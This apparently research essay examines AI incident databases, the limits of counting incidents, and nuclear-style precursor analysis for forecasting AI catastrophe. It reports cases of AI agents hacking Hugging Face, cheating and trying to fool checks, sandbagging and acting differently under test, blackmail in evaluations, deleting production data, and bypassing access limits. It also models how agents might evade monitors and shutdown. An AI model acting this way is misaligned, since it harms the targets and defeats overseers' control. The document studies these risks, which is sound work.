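The intrusion reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some code repositories, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any software it released. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were carrying out the intrusion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

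This case clearly qualifies for every catalogue. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* lists both Hugging Face and OpenAI as harmed parties, which makes OpenAI the developer, the deployer and one of the victims. The monitor's entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), labels the case an incident because of the disruption and the harm to property. It describes the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent", so anyone relying on that entry would not learn that hundreds of agents had worked together. The timeline's rules exclude failures caused by hackers, but they would admit this case because the hacking was itself the failure.

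The AIID dates the incident to 11 July, which is also when Wijk and colleagues put the start of the attack. Hugging Face recovered traces of the agents' activity from 9 July, so it is slightly unclear where the test ended and the attack began. But the misbehaviour had started by 8 July, when agents were coordinating and trying to cheat.

If OpenAI had noticed the agents' early behaviour on the evening of 8 July and stopped the test, the AIID's editors could have recorded at most an issue, and only if OpenAI had told someone. The behaviour could have counted as a hazard under the OECD's definition, but the OECD's monitor depends on news reports, and there might have been none. The behaviour is now publicly recorded in an editor's note to incident 1604, largely because of the agents' later actions.

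If Hugging Face had kept the agents out, the attempt could still have qualified for the AI Incident Database under its rules. Atherton and McGregor count a failed exploit as near harm when a real target was in credible danger and something external prevented the damage, though they warn against counting every blocked probe. In a comparable case already in the database, incident 1828, agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff.

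Events in which a model stops itself are harder to classify. In another 2026 evaluation, an Anthropic research model reportedly broke into a real company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists this as incident 1629 on its *AI agent system developers* page. If the model had stopped one step earlier, it would have come almost as close to harming the company, but the AIID's editors would probably have left the event out because nothing external had stopped it.

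## What incident counts can say about trends

Yampolskiy has predicted since 2016 that AI failures will become more frequent and more severe, and the number of recorded incidents has grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024 and under 100 a year until 2022. In TIME, Booth (2026) reported growth of 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. At that pace the count doubles about every 20 months, which looks much more like an exponential trend than the 2016 timeline did.

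But this trend is in recorded harm, while Yampolskiy's prediction was about failures. Failures can become more common without hurting more people. The number of recorded incidents can also rise while systems become more reliable, if many more people use them or editors get better at finding incidents.

### Two counts of the same period

The OECD's monitor (AIM) records far more incidents than the AIID. According to Stanford HAI, it recorded 435 in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over the six months ending that January, for a total of nearly 2,000. That is more than five times the AIID's total for all of 2025. Stanford HAI's search of the monitor covered only incidents, so hazards don't explain the gap.

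Part of the explanation is capacity, since AIM's software processes far more news than the AIID's editors can, and in many more languages.

The two also differ in what they treat as a separate event. In mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) held about 19,000 incidents and hazards. Two of its entries for 12 November are about suspected cheating with smart glasses in South Korea, both prompted by the same tax accountants' exam. AIM counts a lawsuit against five AI companies as a new incident because the suit cites cyberattacks that had already happened. The AIID's editors would normally attach such a lawsuit to the existing records. AIM also lists as hazards a German drone software company's $30 million funding round and a Federal Reserve governor's warning about jobs.

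AIM's total is therefore closer to a count of news stories about AI harm, and the AIID's total is closer to a count of the cases its editors have had time to write up. The OECD also changed AIM's method in November 2024. Until it has relabelled all the older entries, any comparison across that date partly reflects the change of software.

### What else moves the totals

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and then searched back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

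The search also suggests that the AIID normally misses many incidents. One editor found 15 in a small country by looking for them, so similar searches elsewhere would presumably find many more, and a country with no records may simply not have been searched. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers that wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events are probably overrepresented, while harms inside private organisations or in ordinary administration may be underrepresented.

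The AIID's pace has varied too. It added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, according to an earlier *AI Incident Roundup* by Atherton (2026), and 109 in the next three months, judging by the incident numbering. The 148 that followed were an increase of about a third, but only about a fifth without Kosovo.

Dates cause a different problem. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event if they can find it. Otherwise, editors may use the date of the first known harm, a lawsuit or investigation, or the first public report, or, as a last resort, the publication date of the main source. Harms that develop slowly may have no exact date. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can say exactly when the Dutch childcare benefits scandal began or ended. Recorded dates can also be wrong. For example, the AIID dates a failure of Google's earthquake alerts in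 Turkey to 3 February 2023, three days before the earthquake.

More importantly, editors keep adding incidents to past years. At least 37 of the incidents they added from May to July 2026 have dates in 2025. Those alone would raise Stanford HAI's total for 2025 by about a tenth. The latest year is always the least complete, so comparing it with earlier years makes growth look too slow. Comparing each year's total at the same age, for example three months after the year ended, would be fairer. The AI Incident Database publishes a chart of the delay between each incident and its first report, which could help.

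Merging repeated events also tends to hide growth. Incident 711 covers a US regulator's investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, and Discord's wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users is one incident. If a chatbot makes the same harmful mistake for a thousand people instead of ten, the database may still gain only one incident, with the repeats filed under it as variants. But similar events are sometimes counted separately, as with two delivery robots that hit bus shelters in Chicago two days apart. The rules can also push the count up, because a disinformation campaign and a single video from it may each get a record.

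Some of the growth comes from kinds of incident that barely existed when the database opened. Atherton's roundup groups 19 of the 148 under false citations, invented quotations and similar failures in formal records. Lawyers who file invented citations are easy to find because courts publish their rulings, but there is no such record when a patient at home gets bad advice from a chatbot.

Changes in press attention affect all incident data drawn from news. The OECD sorts the monitor's themes into those whose share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining, but a declining share doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents. If crashes made up 30 of 100 reports one year and 40 of 200 the next, their share would fall from 30% to 20% even though the number of crash reports rose by a third.

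### From counts to rates

Finding out whether AI is becoming safer to use requires dividing the number of incidents by the number of times people use it. Suppose people use AI a billion times in a year and editors record 200 incidents, or 0.2 per million uses. The next year they record 400 incidents, but people use AI four billion times, so the rate falls to 0.1 per million. The additional incidents still harm people, but they aren't evidence that the systems have become less reliable.

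Even this example assumes that editors find the same share of incidents each year. One can write the recorded count as

*C* = *N* × *r* × *q*

where *N* is the number of uses, *r* is the number of harmful incidents per use, and *q* is the share of incidents that reach the database. If journalists had lost interest and *q* had halved, the true number of incidents would have quadrupled and the rate would not have changed at all.

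The AIID's count grew by 55% from 2024 to 2025. That growth is consistent with very different trends in safety, depending on how *N* and *q* changed.

| Growth in use | Share of incidents recorded | Implied change in the rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Unchanged | Down 61% |
| 4 times | Halved | Down 22% |
| 1.5 times | Doubled | Down 48% |
| 1.2 times | Unchanged | Up 29% |

Other industries can estimate *q*. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft get reported. For AI, a researcher could start with the overlap between databases. Suppose one list has 300 incidents, another has 1,000, and 100 are in both. The second list then contains a third of the first list's incidents, which suggests that it contains about a third of all incidents, and that the total is about 3,000. The true total would probably be higher, because both lists would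 draw on the same press and so tend to include the same events.

The right measure of *N* also depends on the harm. Miles driven work well for robotaxis, but the number of times people use AI is a poor measure for fraud, since a scammer can send one fake video to thousands of people. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

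The OECD has tried dividing incident counts by the amount of AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the monitor, reported that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of AI-related news events. By November 2026 the share had fallen, according to the monitor's front page. Dividing by news is a sensible way to correct for journalists' growing interest in AI, but it doesn't account for how much AI is used. A wave of stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share without making any system safer.

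A survey can count incidents without relying on press reports. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders about AI incidents in their organisations, and the share reporting any was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. So incidents may be concentrating in organisations that already have problems, perhaps because they use AI the most. The survey left out China, and companies can report only what they notice and are willing to admit, but I know of no reason to think a count of news reports is a better guide to what happens inside companies.

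### The growth of deliberate harm

In 2021 Williams and Yampolskiy found some degree of malicious intent in 8 of the 92 incidents then in the AIID, or 9%. Four of these were the video game superweapons and the three cases of manipulation on social media. The other four were two hacks (one of a biometric check and one to steal cryptocurrency), a use of AI-generated video and audio to misrepresent a public official, and a group of Wikipedia bots that kept countering one another's edits.

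Atherton's list for May to July 2026 has 27 incidents of scams and impersonation, 25 of political influence operations and 12 of synthetic sexual abuse. Together these account for 64 of the 148 incidents on the list, or 43%.

The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Atherton grouped incidents by theme, not intent. The influence group includes two cases in which chatbots misjudged authentic images connected with the Iran war, while some deliberate acts, such as a ransomware attack, are in other groups. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 influence operations, but leaving out every Kosovo incident would reduce the share only to 37%, so the shift is too large to be a product of that one search.

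Yampolskiy predicted in 2016 that malevolent incidents would multiply, and the AIID supports this better than his own timeline could. But fraud and deception don't account for all the growth. Without the 64 incidents of that kind, the 2026 list still has 84 from three months of editing, as many as the entire database had without malicious intent in 2021.

### Whether incidents are getting worse

The evidence on severity is much weaker. MIT's tracker rates every AIID incident, but the two human reviewers in its pilot study often disagreed about severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that language models can cluster their ratings in a narrow part of the scale, which could hide a real change in severity. It plans to reclassify the whole database with a different model and revised instructions, so the measured trend could change without any new incidents.

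Average severity would be misleading even with perfect ratings. The AIID accepts small harms, and adding many of them would lower the average while the worst incidents got worse.

Looking only at the worst incidents avoids that problem but leaves very few cases. The two people who died in incidents on the 2016 timeline were a factory worker and a driver. The 2026 list includes a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. The strike was far worse than the 2016 timeline's deaths, but the false missile warning of 1983 is still the incident that came closest to killing millions.

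### No catastrophe so far

None of the databases contains a catastrophe of the kind Yampolskiy fears. To see how reassuring this is, suppose that *n* trials have passed without one, and that each trial had the same chance *p* of causing one, independently of the others. The probability of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is the value at which the probability of seeing no failures falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.3% per trial.

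If each use of an AI system counts as a trial, the bound soon becomes tiny, but it applies to an enormous number of future uses. A billion uses without a catastrophe give a bound of three per billion. If people use AI four billion times the next year, a risk at the bound would produce 12 catastrophes on average. A year without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out a very bad year after it, although the true risk could be zero. A billion uses are also not a billion independent trials if all copies of a model share a hidden fault.

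The bigger problem is that the trials aren't comparable. Atherton and McGregor warn that a system from 2022 may differ technically from one with the same name in 2026, and new generations of models are more capable than old ones. If each generation counts as one trial and the risk doubles every time, the bound for the latest generation differs greatly from the bound under constant risk.

| Generations without a catastrophe | Upper bound if the risk is constant | Upper bound for the latest generation if the risk doubles each time |
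|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 86% |
| 100 | 3% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 86% |

The last column doesn't improve because the early systems were too weak to do much damage, so their clean records were almost guaranteed. The next generation has no useful bound, since twice 86% is more than 100%.

The doubling is only an assumption. If safety work reduced the risk with every generation, a clean record would be more reassuring about the next system than the constant-risk bound suggests. But we can't determine from the record which assumption is right.

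### Where the counts are useful

A single well-documented incident can show that something is possible, even without a measure of exposure. Atherton's 2026 list includes an instruction hidden in a Brazilian court petition to manipulate the court's AI, and a request in Morse code that reportedly led a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. Developers of similar systems can now test for these tricks, however rare they are. In two Florida cases, scammers used AI-generated images of missing dogs to ask the owners for vet's fees. Two cases are enough for an animal shelter to warn people, though they can't establish a trend.

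The counts also give a minimum. At least 362 publicly reported incidents in 2025 met the AIID's criteria, though its editors may later merge or remove some. That is too many to dismiss AI harm as hypothetical.

Researchers could turn counts into rates for some narrow kinds of incident. Courts, for example, know how many filings they receive. If they checked a random sample for invented citations every year, they could estimate how often the problem occurs without relying on opposing lawyers to notice it.

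## Harmless warnings and the forecasting of catastrophe

There have been no AI catastrophes to sample, so a forecaster has to work from more frequent events that resemble the early stages of a catastrophe. Courts, by contrast, receive so many filings that they can check a sample for invented citations.

Scott and Yampolskiy collected failures with something like this in mind. They considered a failure more instructive the more the software had been applying intelligence, even in the narrowest sense, because a more powerful AI might apply it too. By that standard, a program that cheats at a game would be worth recording even if it hurts nobody.

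One can build on this an argument that the move from failures to harms cost forecasters something:

1. Before an AI system causes a catastrophe, that system or others like it will probably behave the same way without hurting anyone.
2. Records that select events by harm omit most of these harmless cases.
3. No other record holds the harmless cases in a form that people can compare or count.

### Would a catastrophe give warning?

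The main reason to expect a warning is that severe accidents usually need several things to go wrong. Suppose a disaster happens only if an AI agent tries to leave its test environment, the barrier around it is faulty, and somebody has left a password to a dangerous system within its reach. If each condition holds independently in one run out of a hundred (an invented figure), all three will coincide about once in a million runs. About 29,400 of those runs will have exactly one of the three, and about 300 will have two. People would have thousands of chances to notice a partial accident before the complete one.

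The Hugging Face break-in roughly fits this pattern, since the agents were already exchanging unauthorised messages three days before they attacked. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that other developers then quickly identified similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents. So there had been warnings, but people found them only when they looked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) also predicts a slow start, borrowing Hemingway's line that people go bankrupt "gradually, and then suddenly".

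But the calculation assumes that the steps are independent. A valve can fail while the pump still works, but an AI system that could plan might do nothing suspicious until it could take every step at once, which would leave no partial accidents to record. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) cites experiments in which models changed their behaviour when a prompt hinted at a test, and others in which models deliberately did badly to improve their chances of deployment. These experiments don't show that any model is waiting for an opportunity to act, but they make the assumption of independence harder to defend.

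One reply is that AI systems would hide their behaviour clumsily before they could hide it well, so earlier models would give it away. This is plausible, but developers train models to stop any misbehaviour they catch, which could remove the clumsy attempts and leave the skilful ones. A fall in warnings could then reflect either less concealment or better concealment. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

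Deliberate misuse may also give little warning. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon with AI might succeed at the first serious attempt. The harmless precursors would consist of refused requests and failed plans, which are mostly recorded in companies' private logs.

The first premise is therefore strong for accidents that need a chain of separate faults, but weaker when a capable system or person has a reason to stay hidden.

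### How much the harm databases miss

The AIID excludes failures confined to tests, and the OECD's monitor can list them as hazards only if the press covers them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, provide the best evidence of how much these rules leave out. They found 698 cases in five months in which AI systems seemed to act against people's intentions or to conceal something, and report that the AIID had captured only a small fraction of them. One of the researchers, Simon Mylius, also built the tool behind MIT's incident tracker.

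The harm test is only part of the reason, since some of the 698 cases caused harm. In one, the coding agent Claude Code deleted a company's entire production infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions. That case would qualify under the AIID's rules, but the database's editors depend on the press, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues suspect that journalists tend to pass over technical incidents in which nobody dies. Even if the AIID accepted harmless failures, it would still miss most of those that never became news.

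Other warnings don't count as incidents because they happen in a laboratory. Matias and Zhang were more concerned by a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto than by the break-in at Hugging Face. The Toronto researchers showed that a computer worm could run on publicly available AI models, using only local machines, and change its methods as it moved between devices. Under the AIID's rules this is a proof of concept, so it is at most an issue until someone releases such a worm.

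### How nuclear regulators score harmless events

Reactor cores seldom melt, so nuclear regulators have the same shortage of disasters to learn from. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has searched reports of smaller troubles for precursors, and has estimated how close each one came to damaging a reactor's core. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two kinds of score:

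- If something happened, such as a plant losing its outside power supply, analysts estimate the probability of core damage given that event and whatever equipment had failed.
- If safety equipment was merely broken or out of service, they estimate how much this raised the probability of core damage during the time it was unavailable.

Broken equipment counts as a precursor if it raised the probability by at least one in a million. For events, the threshold varies by plant and is often higher. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000.

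These scores put different kinds of things on one scale. Wei and Heim distinguish between hazards (conditions inside a system), situations (in which the system meets an outside environment), and near misses. The NRC can compare a generator that would not have started with a hurricane that cut off a plant's power, since both bring the core measurably closer to damage.

*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes the screening of 165 reports from 2024. Analysts dismissed 141 at the first stage and analysed the other 24, nine of which were precursors. They identified a tenth precursor from an inspection finding for which the plant had filed no report.

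The tenth case was at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, where a backup diesel generator failed during a 24-hour test. The failure counted as a precursor, at least provisionally, because the plant might have needed the generator in an emergency, and it would not have worked. Earlier that year, a transformer fire at Waterford had shut down the reactor and taken the fire brigade 41 minutes to put out. The fire did not count as a precursor because analysts put the chance of core damage at six in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million.

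A collection of dramatic events would have included the fire and left out the generator test. The AIID's exclusion of test failures has a similar effect. But the generator test differs from tests of AI systems in an important way, because the generator is the same machine the plant would rely on in an emergency, and it can't detect whether it is being tested.

Scoring also keeps the count from being misleading. American plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk, but a simple count would give them less than 3% of the weight.

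### A worked example for AI

All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI agent gets out of its test environment overnight, does nothing with its freedom, and staff find it in the morning. To cause a disaster, it would have had to get past three more safeguards: a firewall that fails to stop one such agent in 20, a monitor that misses one in 10, and staff who fail to shut it down in time once in 50 alarms. If the safeguards fail independently, with probabilities *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, the chance of a disaster given the escape is

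*P* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃ = 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 1/10,000

The NRC would classify a reactor event with that score as important. If the monitor had been switched off that night, the middle term would be 1 and the score would rise to 1 in 1,000, even though the agent had behaved the same way.

A switched-off monitor also deserves a score of its own, even if no agent escapes. Suppose that agents escape once a year on average, and that the monitor was off for a tenth of a year. The added probability of a disaster is then roughly

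(1/1,000 − 1/10,000) × 1/10 = 9/100,000

None of the AI databases would normally have an entry for this, because nothing happened.

An analyst can use scores like these to forecast disasters without having seen one. If 200 agents escaped in a year, each with a score of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of disasters that year would be 0.02, or about one every 50 years at that rate.

The weak point is again the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. An agent clever enough to beat the firewall is probably better than average at fooling the monitor, and if the monitor is fooled, the staff get no alarm. Suppose the monitor misses six in 10 of the agents that beat the firewall, and the staff then fail half the time. The score becomes 1/20 × 6/10 × 1/2, or 1.5%, which is 150 times the earlier estimate. The clean record would do little to distinguish the two estimates, because 200 escapes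 without a disaster would only just rule out the higher one at the 95% level.

For a reactor, analysts have good grounds for choosing between such estimates. For AI, most of the inputs are missing or very rough.

| Input | For reactors | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of the accident | Core damage | No agreed one, though some laws set thresholds for deaths and financial damage |
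| Reports of harmless events | Plants must file them | Mostly press stories, social media posts and voluntary disclosures |
| A map of the routes from event to accident | A computer model of each plant | Rough scenarios |
| The chance that each safeguard fails | Equipment records and regular tests | Occasional tests, often of models that companies soon replace |
| How long a safeguard was down | Plant records, often to the hour | Companies seldom publish it |

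The map may be the hardest to supply. Engineers know what a reactor's pumps are connected to, but an AI agent with internet access could take a route that nobody has mapped. Precursor analysis would work best for narrow questions, such as how likely an agent is to escape from a particular company's test environment, and worst for the most general question, whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all.

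### Loophole lists and laboratory tests

People do record harmless AI failures outside the incident databases. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, published a list of examples of "specification gaming", in which a system satisfies the letter of its goal without doing what its designers wanted. In one example, a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the ball. The list also includes Eurisko's cheating, which all three databases would probably reject.

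This list is closer to the 2016 timeline than anything else now in use, and it is better in one way, because each case shows a mismatch between a stated goal and an intended one, so a reader learns why the system misbehaved. But researchers contribute cases because the cases are clever or funny, and the list doesn't record how many systems people trained without trouble, so nobody could use it to tell whether loophole-seeking is becoming more common.

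System cards and evaluators' reports, by contrast, can give rates, because the testers know how many times they ran each test. If a model threatens blackmail in 40 of 100 runs and its successor does so in 4 of 100, the two rates can be compared, provided the test stayed the same. Tests often change, because companies write their own and replace them as models improve or learn to recognise them. The rates also come from situations that testers made unusually tempting, so multiplying them by the number of real users wouldn't predict how many people will receive a threat.

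The METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the closest AI equivalent to an NRC event analysis. But it does not estimate how likely a much worse outcome was, and it is hard to see what data could have supported such an estimate.

The largest collection of harmless cases is probably private. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved unexpectedly. Even a random sample of these would give outsiders better data on precursors than all the public lists combined.

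### Reports of lost control

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X, where users post screenshots of AI systems behaving strangely. They looked for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's developers or users do not share. They also included related behaviour that showed only one of these two elements, such as openly ignoring an instruction, and did not require harm in either case.

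Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. One language model discarded everything clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420. A stronger model scored these from 0 to 9 for how convincing the evidence was, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. After removing duplicates, they had 698 cases with a score of at least 5. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, only one reached 8, and none reached 9.

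The case that scored 8 involved an agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After the volunteer who maintained it refused, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. Its owner later released its instructions, which had not explicitly asked for anything of the kind. Lower-scoring cases include some that would interest a precursor analyst more:

- An agent that had lost its access to the chat service Discord took over another agent's account and went on posting.
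- A coding agent that was allowed only to make plans reportedly started a second agent with permission to carry them out.
- An agent that could not delete files by the normal method found a method that nobody had blocked.

In each case a safeguard failed and little else happened. An engineer trying to estimate *s*₁ in the example above would want these cases, although there is no reason to record them in a harm database.

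They do not supply *s*₁, however, because nobody knows how many agents met a similar barrier and respected it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that they lack this denominator. They found 4.9 times as many cases in the last month as in the first, while all posts that might concern scheming grew only 1.7 times. This comparison is a sensible check on whether people were just discussing the subject more, but it can't correct for increased use of agents. Several popular agent products came out during those months, and if people used agents five times as much, the rate of misbehaviour may not have risen.

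Later figures are also hard to reconcile with steady growth. The Loss of Control Observatory, which continues this work, recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double June's number, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). But Shaffer Shane and colleagues had already found 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. Either the count fell in the spring and recovered, or the method changed. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) puts the total at more than 1,600 for the year to late August. For comparison, Atherton reported that the AIID added 148 incidents of every kind from May to July.

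OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) classifies the news story about the July figures as one describing "multiple realized harms". The OECD's monitor therefore records over 300 cases of varying seriousness as a single entry.

The cases themselves are open to doubt, because people can fake screenshots and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour. Scheming is also hard to distinguish from incompetence. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have ignored its instructions or misunderstood them, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that misunderstanding may better explain the most harmful cases in their collection. The distinction matters less for a precursor analyst than it seems, because either way the files are gone and the safeguard that should have protected them failed, though the motive does matter for predicting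 what the agent would do next.

Two human reviewers had a kappa agreement score of 0.70 on 52 test posts, compared with 0.31 for severity in MIT's pilot. The sample deliberately included posts with no sign of scheming, which makes agreement easier, so this is only modest evidence that people can judge misbehaviour more consistently than harm.

The scores also don't measure how close an event came to catastrophe. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' scores mainly reflect the strength of the evidence, so a well-documented prank could outrank a poorly documented attempt to disable a power station. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), published by Apollo Research, grades events as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control, according to how badly they affect people and how hard it would be to stop the harm. These grades are useful for comparing scenarios, but a harmless escape would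 rank low on both measures even if only luck had kept it harmless.

### California's rule on deception

A law could force companies to disclose what outsiders can't see. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers of the most powerful models must report:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
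2. harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the last can apply when nobody has been harmed. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The usual 15-day deadline shortens to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

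The fourth category resembles a precursor rule, but it is narrow. The model must have deceived its developer, so an agent that lies to a customer doesn't count, which would exclude most of the cases from X. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception also rules out the blackmail in Anthropic's system card, even if it counts as deception. Reporting is optional for models trained with less than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the Toronto worm, which ran on models small enough for local machines, would probably be exempt from mandatory reporting too.

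The Hugging Face agents are a closer case. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke deception, and the agents tried to defeat a check they believed existed. But an employee of the company that has to file the report would be the first to decide whether trying to fool a nonexistent check subverts a developer's controls, and whether the episode materially increased catastrophic risk.

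An agent that openly ignores an order to stop has deceived nobody, so it would not qualify either, unless it injured someone or caused a catastrophe. The NRC's approach is broader because it requires a report when important safety equipment fails, whatever the reason.

Even good reports will not help outside forecasters much, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. Starting in January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but its information will be anonymous and aggregated. Secrecy can make companies more candid, and Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability. US aviation deals with this by running separate programmes, including at least eight voluntary ones for different groups of employees. But the NRC publishes its analyses of individual precursors and names the plants, so a regulator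 can get reports without secrecy.

Another provision of SB 53 does more to inform the public. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card. California law now requires part of what companies used to publish by choice, though they may redact trade secrets and security details.

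| Record | What gets in | What a forecaster still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Krakovna's list | Systems that exploit loopholes in their goals | The number of systems that did not |
| System cards | Results of a company's tests | Tests that stay the same between companies and models |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Public evidence of disobedience or concealment | The amount of use, and the systems' logs |
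| SB 53 reports | Catastrophic harm, some injuries, and some deception of developers | The details of each case |

The third premise, that no comparable record exists, therefore still holds, though less strongly than in 2020. Harmless cases are now recorded, but they are scattered across collections with different definitions, so nobody can add them together.

### Was there a forecast to lose?

The strongest objection to the argument is that the old approach never produced a useful forecast of catastrophe. The 2016 timeline did not measure how much the systems were used or estimate how close any entry had come to disaster. Making harm the criterion for inclusion in later databases therefore meant losing, at most, a chance to build a forecasting tool. The NRC's example suggests that building one would have required reporting duties and engineering models that a volunteer project could not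 have supplied.

The choice still had a drawback. The NRC has decades of records on precursors, so it can see that backup generators have recently failed unusually often, with 16 failures in three years, equal to the most in the programme's history. Nobody can now find out how often chatbots in 2018 ignored an instruction to stop. Even a crude record of such cases, kept the same way every year, would have been useful by now.

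Another reply is that laboratory misbehaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give a fair list of the problems with such tests. The scenarios can be artificial, a prompt can push a model into playing an evil AI, and the results often show that a model can do something but not that it tends to. Partly to answer this objection, they looked at real use and found models lying, evading restrictions and using other accounts without authorisation. They found no models deliberately underperforming or pretending to be better aligned, but they consider those behaviours specific to tests and training.

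Some models also showed the reverse of the expected problem. They wrongly concluded that a real user was testing them and changed their answers. If this is common, behaviour in tests may be a better guide to ordinary use than critics think. Still, these cases establish only that the behaviour occurs. We can use them to identify a possible step from event to accident, but not to estimate its probability.

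The remaining reply is that forecasters do need precursors, but may find them among ordinary harms. Fraud and fake videos might slowly destroy people's trust in banks, courts and elections, and so lead to catastrophe without any AI system escaping or deceiving its developer. The early signs would be the scams and influence operations that the AIID already records, which a list of harmless loopholes would leave out.

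For that kind of catastrophe, harm is the better test. But the databases record separate events, and they would also have to record how the harms add up. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a study that reports only a general pattern as an issue, which puts evidence of a slow decline in the same tier as the street signs that fooled an algorithm. Elections also have no equivalent of a nuclear reactor's core damage probability. A forecaster would need to know how many convincing fakes a country's voters can see before they stop believing real evidence, and nobody has a good estimate of that.
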